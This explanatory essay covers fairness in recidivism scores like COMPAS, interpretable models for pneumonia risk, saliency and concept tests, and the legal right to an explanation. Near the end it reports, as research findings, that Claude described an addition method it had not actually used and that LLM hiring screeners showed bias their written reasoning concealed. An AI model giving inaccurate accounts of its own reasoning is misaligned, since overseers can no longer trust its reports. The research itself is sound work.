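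Simple algebra shows why the criteria conflict when base rates differ. Let *x* be a group's average score for people who do not reoffend, and *y* its average score for people who do. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate *p*, so *p* = (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*, or *x* = *p*(1 + *x* − *y*). If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the equation can hold for both only when *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. Everyone who will reoffend then scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as a score meets all three conditions, although such a score is useless to a judge.

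Even a score that only nearly meets the three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result applies equally to risk estimates made without computers, such as those a parole board makes by talking to people.

### What the theorems leave open

A tool can still equalise some of these rates by letting others differ, though mathematics can't determine whether the result is better. In the worked example, if the tool kept the PPV at 0.6 and lowered the first group's false positive rate to 28 per cent, it would miss 60 per cent of that group's reoffenders, compared with 35 per cent of the other group's.

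The size of the gap depends partly on how the tool is designed, so the theorem does not account for all of it. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (Miconi, 2017) points out that more accurate prediction tends to narrow the gap. However, extra data do not always improve accuracy much. *Predictive Power at What Cost?* (Jabri, 2019) reports that in Broward County, adding information about defendants' neighbourhoods barely improved prediction and substantially widened the gap in false positive rates.

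*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) shows that calibrated scores can be compatible with equal error rates if the error rates are those of the yes-or-no labels derived from the scores. Suppose the base rates are again 51 and 39 per cent, and a tool can label people with a false positive rate of 30 per cent and a false negative rate of 35 per cent in both groups. In the first group, about 69 per cent of people labelled high risk and 34 per cent of those labelled low risk will reoffend. In the second, 58 and 24 per cent will. If the tool uses these four percentages as its scores, the scores are calibrated, because each matches the reoffending rate of the people who receive it. A single cutoff of 50 per cent reproduces the original labels in both groups, so the error rates are also equal.

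This contradicts neither theorem. Predictive parity fails because 69 per cent of people labelled high-risk reoffend in one group and 58 per cent in the other. The average scores of people who do not reoffend also differ between the groups, so one of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions fails. The method needs data informative enough to reach the required error rates, but when Reich and Vijaykumar applied it to COMPAS, they could remove the gap in error rates while keeping calibration.

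That improves on the common summary that calibration and equal error rates are incompatible. But the method reduces accuracy and uses group membership to construct the scores. The cutoff is the same for everyone, but the scores the judge sees already treat defendants differently by race. Anyone who objects to openly using different cutoffs may object to this too.

### Whether the false positive gap is unfair

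The philosopher Robert Long thinks the demand for equal false positive rates is mistaken. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, imagines choosing people for a caving trip that is dangerous for anyone over six feet tall. The organisers know only each person's stride length, and men and women with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall. Men are taller on average, so a rule based on stride might wrongly exclude 40 of the 80 men who would fit, but only 20 of the 100 women. The false positive rates are 50 per cent for men and 20 per cent for women, yet the rule has not overestimated any man's height relative to a woman's.

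To equalise the rates, the organisers would have to turn away some women with the same stride as men they accept. In Broward County, this would mean jailing white defendants at scores at which Black defendants go free, although both are equally likely to be arrested again. Long argues that fairness means setting a threshold that gives proper weight to the interests of everyone it might wrong, and that once the threshold is right, fairness requires calibration but not equal false positive rates.

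The false positive rate can also fall without anyone being better off. If the Broward police had arrested about 1,640 more Black people who posed no risk, and COMPAS had correctly scored all of them low, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have fallen to the rate for white defendants.

A defendant still has reason to care about the false positive rate. Miconi observes that predictive parity concerns what a judge wants to know, which is how likely a person with a given label is to reoffend. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of being flagged anyway, and that is the false positive rate. Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer gives priority to the defendant's question.

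Chouldechova calculated how the gap affects punishment if a high-risk label brings a harsher penalty. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between two groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the label added twelve months in jail, then based on the Broward figures, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more, on average, than white defendants who did not reoffend.

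Long is right that the gap does not show that the score is biased against individuals. It does show who is harmed by the tool's mistakes, and that depends on what courts do with the label. If a high score brought a cash grant instead of jail, equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants, which would deny some of them the money. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, point out that courts could also offer help with childcare or transport, or send reminders of court dates. A mistaken high score does little harm if it only leads to a text message, so a milder response to high scores would reduce the harm without changing the formula.

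### Arrests in place of crimes

The dispute rests on one county's records, which ProPublica processed incorrectly. It kept people with a new arrest however recently they had been scored, but kept people without one only if it had two full years of records for them. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that this raised the measured rate of reoffending from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent.

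The false positive and false negative rates barely changed, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. Each rate is calculated only among people who reoffended or only among people who did not, so adding extra reoffenders doesn't much affect the share that COMPAS flagged. The predictive values do change. If the overall error rates stayed the same, the share of high-risk people who reoffended would fall from 61 to about 52 per cent. The base rates of 51 and 39 per cent used above are also too high, but the fairness criteria still conflict as long as the corrected rates differ.

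A more serious problem is that rearrest is only a proxy for crime. Suppose that 40 per cent of people in each of two groups commit a new offence, and the police arrest half of the offenders in one group but only a quarter in the other. The recorded base rates will be 20 and 10 per cent. A score that is perfectly calibrated for rearrest will then rate the first group as twice as risky, even though both groups offend at the same rate. Northpointe's defence and ProPublica's error rates both depend on rearrest records, so neither can settle whether COMPAS predicts crime fairly.

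The example exaggerates a real problem. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) cites figures showing that Black and white Americans are about equally likely to use marijuana illegally, but that police arrest Black people for possessing it at about twice the rate. Risk scores also use earlier arrests, so the distortion can affect the inputs as well as the outcome. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who stay in jail cannot be rearrested, and developers usually leave them out of the training data. The model therefore has little data on the kind of defendant whom judges rarely release.

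Christian notes that such tools try to predict both missed court dates, which the court always knows about, and nonviolent offences, which usually go unrecorded. Whether an offence is recorded depends heavily on where the police are looking. Judged by how reliably the outcome is recorded, the best-founded COMPAS score is the one for failure to appear, which ProPublica did not analyse.

Even good records leave part of the problem unsolved. NAPSA, the US association of pretrial services agencies, says that missed court dates are often unintentional or unavoidable and considers "failure to appear" too broad a category. Some courts even count lateness as a failure to appear. The recorded event is therefore broader than the flight a judge may be worried about.

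### The public discussion Christian hoped for

Societies keep words like "justice" and "fairness" deliberately vague, but building a model requires someone to choose a number. Christian was optimistic about these choices in *How Should a Society Be?*, a conversation that the website Edge published in December 2016. He predicted a "civic conversation" about them and thought that within five or ten years people had a chance to "come together as a polis" and say precisely what they meant.

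Ten years later, COMPAS has become the most studied case in algorithmic fairness, according to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). MIT Technology Review invited its readers to adjust the tool and try to make it fairer. *Transparency and Fairness in Algorithms and Criminal Justice* (2020), a presentation to the New Mexico Legislature, asked whether an algorithm should ever be used to help detain someone before trial, and whether recording a rearrest as a zero or one could capture its circumstances.

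Decisions about actual tools have looked less like Christian's polis. The Intercept (2020) quoted an organiser for bail reform who called risk assessment in many places "a totally political, manipulated, secret process". It also reported that judges appeared to ignore the tools' recommendations. Californians did vote that year on a law to replace cash bail with risk assessments, but the ballot didn't let them choose between definitions of fairness. About 56 per cent of voters rejected the law. The bail industry had campaigned against it, and so had civil rights groups that distrusted the scores.

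The law has mostly restricted how officials use scores rather than defining fairness. In July 2016, two months after ProPublica's article, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to keep considering COMPAS at sentencing, provided that the score did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned predictions of crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. A tool that also relies on a criminal record would probably escape the ban and count as a high-risk system, which the Act permits under conditions. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report that courts and parole boards across the United States still use recidivism scores. The COMPAS formula remains a trade secret.

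Part of the debate has moved away from prediction. *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human–computer interaction* (2026) describes how a system for the same decisions might look under six conceptions of justice. One such system would assess what defendants need and whether release or some other help would meet those needs. Predicting reoffending is central only under a conception that weighs the harms of release against those of detention.

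People who support using prediction still disagree about the effects of fairness constraints. Critics say the constraints make predictions worse, so that courts release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai tested this by training ordinary models on the COMPAS data and then requiring them to label equal shares of each group high risk. Accuracy fell by 31 per cent for Black defendants and 4.5 per cent for everyone else. The number of Black defendants wrongly rated high risk fell from 63 to 2, while the number wrongly rated low risk rose from 107 to 250.

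They nevertheless consider this drawback overstated, because "wrongly" here means that the prediction disagreed with the arrest records. If those records exaggerate offending by Black people, some of the lost accuracy was in predicting policing rather than offending. In the example of two groups that behave identically, labelling equal shares of each group high risk would be exactly right.

The argument undermines the usual measure of the loss, but it does not show that there is no loss. That would be true only if bias in arrests accounted for the whole difference between the groups' records. There is substantial evidence of such bias, especially for drug offences, but it is much harder to establish how large the bias is for the offences that most worry a judge.

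## The pneumonia model and the search for readable predictions

Hospitals record deaths far more reliably than the police record crimes, so a model that predicts deaths avoids most of the problems with arrest records, but it can still learn something dangerous. Christian's chapter on transparency begins with a large American research project of the mid-1990s, which tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Home treatment is cheaper, and for low-risk patients it is also safer, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

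Rich Caruana, then a graduate student, worked on the neural networks, which were the most accurate models in the project. Two decades later, he and his colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015). The dataset covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, and lists 46 facts about each, from age and blood pressure to chest X-ray findings.

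The project measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset the network scored 0.86, while logistic regression, a simple method that turns a weighted sum into a probability, scored 0.77. On the 14,199 patients the network's lead was only about 0.02. The researchers still decided the network was too risky to try on real patients and used logistic regression instead.

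### Why asthma looked safe

The warning came from a less accurate method that produced readable rules. According to one of these rules, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than those without it.

This was true of the patients in the data. Doctors knew that pneumonia is especially dangerous for people with asthma, so they usually sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than the average pneumonia patient. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner. The model's data showed which patients had asthma and which survived, but not the care that linked the two.

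Suppose that 20 per cent of asthma patients would die if treated at home, that intensive care reduces this to 5 per cent, and that 11 per cent of other patients die. A model trained on the hospital's records correctly predicts a 5 per cent risk for asthma patients. If the hospital sends them home because of this prediction, they lose the intensive care that kept their risk low, and 20 per cent of them die. The records show how many patients die when doctors treat them as usual, but the admission decision depends on how many would die without that treatment.

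Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on how the prediction is used. A health insurer wants to know how patients fare under the care they normally get, and Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, describes the unrepaired model as correct for that purpose.

The researchers inferred that the neural network had learned the asthma rule, though nobody had found it there, because the network had trained on the same data and was better at finding patterns. They could have fixed the asthma problem by removing asthma patients from the data and retraining, but they worried about rules they hadn't thought of. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get unusually aggressive treatment, and the network might then recommend sending them home.

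### One curve for each variable

Caruana's remedy was a *generalised additive model*, a method statisticians had developed in the 1980s. Logistic regression gives each variable a single weight, so its effect can only rise or fall in a straight line. An additive model gives each variable a curve of any shape and adds up the results. Caruana and colleagues used a version that also includes some pairs of variables:

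log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

*p* is the probability of death and β₀ is a baseline. Each *f*ⱼ is the curve for one variable, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is the surface for a pair of variables. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, so the contributions can add up to any number while the probability stays between 0 and 1.

With a baseline risk of about 10 per cent, β₀ is about −2.2. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If the fever adds 1 and nothing else contributes, the total is −0.85, which corresponds to a risk of about 30 per cent. A doctor can see that age and fever account for the extra 20 percentage points. Pairs are useful when the effect of one fact depends on another. In this model, for example, cancer adds most to the risk of the youngest patients.

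Caruana and colleagues compared the method with two others that combine many decision trees and are hard to read, random forests and LogitBoost. They also tried it on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. These were the AUC scores:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
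| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single curves | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The comparison does not include a neural network. If the old network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data, it performed about as well as the best additive model.

The new model also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but a doctor can see its asthma term and set it to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so removing one does not bias the average prediction. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining would be less reliable, because the curves for related variables might change to compensate. A doctor has to choose any replacement value, because too few asthma patients in the records went without special care to estimate it from the data.

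The other curves showed more suspicious patterns. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, probably for the same reason as asthma. This supports the decision not to use the network, but it also shows a limit of readable models, since the project had used some in the 1990s and no one had noticed these two problems. Someone with enough medical knowledge to recognize such patterns as suspicious still has to look for them, and that gets harder as models grow. The model for hospital readmissions had 4,456 terms, and Caruana and colleagues illustrated it by showing the six most important ones for each of three patients.

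The curves also can't establish why patients died, even though they show exactly how an additive model reached its prediction. Risk jumps at about age 67, perhaps because people retire and their insurance changes, and again at 86, perhaps because doctors treat the very old differently. Either jump could also come from chance or from something missing from the data.

### How little a good formula needs

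The case for simple formulas is older than working neural networks. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, another of Christian's subjects, compared expert judgement with deliberately crude formulas. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) put the variables on a common scale, used common sense to decide whether each should count for or against, and weighted them equally. He also tried random weights, keeping only whether each variable counted for or against. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome in five studies. The last column shows how regression, which fits its weights to past data, performed on new cases.

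| Outcome | Average judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by professors | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

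Equal weights beat the average judge in every comparison, and they beat regression in three of the four studies where Dawes could compare the two. Fitted weights are unstable when data are scarce, and Dawes thought they needed at least 15 or 20 cases per variable. The grade studies had 90 students for ten variables. Regression easily beat equal weights in the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients for eleven variables.

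Crude weights do well because moderate changes to them barely affect the ranking. Take two uncorrelated variables *X* and *Y*, each with variance 1. The sums *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* weight the variables quite differently, but their correlation is 0.8, since their covariance is 4 and each has a variance of 5.

Some of these studies were small. The comparison with the admissions committee in the fourth row rests on only 23 students. In Dawes's account, experts are also still needed to choose the variables and to know whether each one raises or lowers the predicted outcome. In the pneumonia data, the fitted models had the direction for asthma backwards for the decision at hand, whereas a doctor asked only for the direction would have counted asthma as a danger.

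### A rule list against COMPAS

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has spent much of her career building models that people can read at a glance. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a paper she co-wrote, describe a program that searches for short lists of rules. Given ProPublica's Broward County data, it produced this one for predicting an arrest within two years:

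1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Across ten divisions of the data into training and test cases, lists found in this way were right 66.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 66.0 per cent for COMPAS. Both figures are modest, since predicting "no arrest" for everyone in ProPublica's data would be right about 55 per cent of the time.

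The program minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty λ for each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so the program calculates the best score that any extension of a partial list could achieve. If that score is worse than that of the best complete list found so far, the program discards all extensions of the partial list. When the search ends, the program has proved that no other list built from the same candidate rules has a better score on the training data.

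The proof covers only the arithmetic and does not show that the list is just. The list still predicts arrests rather than crimes, and Angelino and colleagues warn against using it to make policy because it is not a causal model. But anyone can see its faults and object to them. For example, it predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record.

Outsiders can't inspect COMPAS this way. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes models too complicated for anyone to understand from models that a company keeps secret. COMPAS is probably simple enough to understand, but its owner won't publish it. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to reconstruct part of it. Its documentation describes a formula in which age has a fixed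 weight, so the lowest scores at each age should fall on a straight line. Instead, they seem to follow a line that bends at about 33 and again at 50. If so, ProPublica's regression, which assumed a straight line, could have mistaken an effect of age for one of race. However, Rudin and her colleagues had no questionnaire answers about work, education or drug use, and only the company can check their reconstruction.

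Secrecy also hides ordinary mistakes. If staff enter 1 per cent of answers wrongly, about three-quarters of forms with 137 answers will contain at least one error, compared with 3 per cent of forms for a rule list that needs three facts.

Eric Loomis, the defendant in the Wisconsin case that allowed judges to consider COMPAS, argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how the program weighed his answers. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the state's Supreme Court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report and dispute the result with other evidence. This would let him correct a wrong number of arrests, but he still wouldn't know how much each arrest had raised his score. In June 2017, the US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

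### Explanations added afterwards

A common alternative is to keep the complicated model and build a second, simpler one to explain it. Rudin objects that the explanation must sometimes be wrong, because a perfectly faithful one could replace the original. The second model may also match the first one's predictions by relying on different factors. If the first model uses age and criminal record, and both are correlated with race, the second might reproduce most of its outputs with the rule "predict arrest if the defendant is Black". A judge would then wrongly believe that the first model used race.

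This argument is convincing when the explanation has to justify a prison sentence, but weaker when an engineer is looking for faults and can test an imperfect clue. Rudin also makes the broader claim that high-stakes decisions rarely require a compromise between accuracy and readability. On tables of meaningful facts, such as age or previous arrests, simple and complicated methods usually perform about equally well. She proposes banning black boxes wherever a readable model performs as well.

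Readable predictions are harder to make from photographs and sentences. A pixel has no fixed meaning the way "has asthma" does, so a doctor would learn nothing from a curve showing the effect of pixel 4,017. Rudin accepts that deep networks are much more accurate at vision, though she thinks researchers can build some readability into them without losing accuracy. For the networks people already use, the remaining option is to examine how they work internally.

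*Saliency maps* colour the parts of a picture that matter most to a network's answer. The basic version uses backpropagation to calculate how much the score for, say, "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly. Such a map might reveal that a network is relying on something irrelevant. Rudin cites a network that relied on the word "portable" printed on X-rays, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's illness. But a map shows only which parts of the picture the network is using. In one of her examples, the same photograph of a dog produces nearly identical maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

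Some saliency maps barely depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned remained. The maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed. They still outlined the bird, much as a simple edge detector would. Maps from plain gradients and ordinary GradCAM did change.

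*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes depends on the task. When pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation also passed. The original result still shows that a network that has learned nothing can produce a convincing map. Researchers still use the test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), but it is a minimal requirement, because passing only shows that a map depends on the network's weights.

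*Feature visualisation* works in the opposite direction, keeping the network fixed and adjusting a picture, starting from noise, until the score for some label is as high as possible. When Google researchers did this for "dumbbell" in 2015, the pictures showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The training pictures had probably never shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it. As with the four-cell perceptron without its wide left-hand card, training gave the network no way to separate two things that always came together.

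A third method tests for ideas that people can name. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, call it TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. To find out whether redness matters to "fire engine", a researcher collects some red pictures and some random ones and records the numbers they produce in one layer of the network. A simple classifier finds the boundary between the two sets, and the vector *v* at right angles to it points towards "red". For a picture *x*, the sensitivity to red is

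*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

where *f*(*x*) is the layer's output and *h* is the score for "fire engine" calculated from it. A positive result means that a small step towards red makes "fire engine" more likely. The TCAV score is the share of fire-engine pictures for which this happens. Because even a meaningless set of pictures yields some vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard concepts whose scores are not consistently different from one half.

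Red did matter for fire engines, and *FastCAV* (2025), which calculates the vectors faster, found the same. Christian points out that such a network might be unsafe in Australia, where fire engines are often white and neon yellow. The method can only test concepts that someone thinks to try, so it would have caught the asthma problem only if a researcher had already suspected asthma.

### Is the black box going away?

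After the book came out, Christian told CITRIS that the reputation of deep networks as black boxes "is going away". As evidence, he cited work by Kim and by Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, on looking inside networks. He also cited Caruana and Rudin, who had mostly shown that people could do without a black box. That is good news for hospitals and courts but has little bearing on language models.

Researchers have since made real progress in tracing how language models reach their answers. In March 2025, a team at Anthropic published traces of the steps inside its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated an internal representation of Texas and then one of Austin. When the researchers substituted California for Texas inside the model, it answered Sacramento. This experiment is much better evidence than a plausible picture,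 because the researchers changed the supposed cause and got the effect they predicted.

The traces also showed why asking a model to explain itself is unreliable. To add 36 and 59, Claude used one path for the approximate size of the answer and another for its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard method of carrying the one. But the tracing method gave the team satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a short prompt could take hours to analyse. It also relies on a more readable substitute for parts of the model, so Rudin's objection to approximate explanations applies to it too. Experiments on the original model can catch some of the errors. Later in 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it was turning from complete reverse engineering to more limited, practical goals.

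Partial understanding of a model can already be useful. In 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested language models as recruiters. Simply telling the models not to discriminate seemed to work until the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of itself and an instruction to select only the best candidates. The models then favoured Black and female applicants, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points. Their written reasoning did not reveal the bias.

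Karvonen and Marks found the internal directions that tracked race and gender and held them at a neutral value while the models ran. The gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, with little loss of general ability. Their method resembles the one Bolukbasi and colleagues used on word embeddings, and other directions may still contain some information about race or gender. But Karvonen and Marks judged success by the hiring decisions, including cases where a model could infer race from an applicant's college, so their result doesn't depend on whether the vectors look neutral.

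Christian has worked on the problem himself, publishing a study in 2025 with Hannah Rose Kirk and others of ten reward models, which score answers as people would and help to train chatbots. The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as the answer. Models built for similar purposes disagreed considerably, and they tended to overrate common words. Some gave troublingly low scores to words for certain identity groups, possibly because training against harmful content had taught them to avoid the subject of prejudice by marking down mentions of its targets. One-word answers are an unusual test for models that normally score whole replies, but few people had checked what these models reward.

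On this evidence, Christian was right about the direction of progress but too optimistic about its speed. Researchers can now find and change particular things inside a language model, but they can't read the model the way a doctor can read the asthma curve.

### A right to an explanation

European law promised people an explanation of automated decisions before anyone could reliably provide one. Christian discusses the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018 and restricts fully automated decisions that have serious consequences. It also entitles the people affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation explicitly mentions a right to an explanation only in its non-binding preamble, and lawyers argued for years about whether the right existed. Rudin complained that the law did not require a readable model or clearly require explanations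 to be accurate.

The EU's Court of Justice settled part of this in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not.

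That last suggestion is practical, since a company can test changes to the inputs without understanding the model. Rudin considers such explanations inadequate for high-stakes decisions. An applicant who learns that €1,000 less debt would have secured a loan still cannot tell whether the rest of the calculation was sensible, or how to allow for a fact the model never considered.

The court was firmer about secrecy, ruling that a company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see. In Wisconsin, the judge who sentenced Loomis had seen no more of the formula than Loomis had. The regulation would not have helped someone in Loomis's position even in Europe, because it does not cover criminal sentencing.
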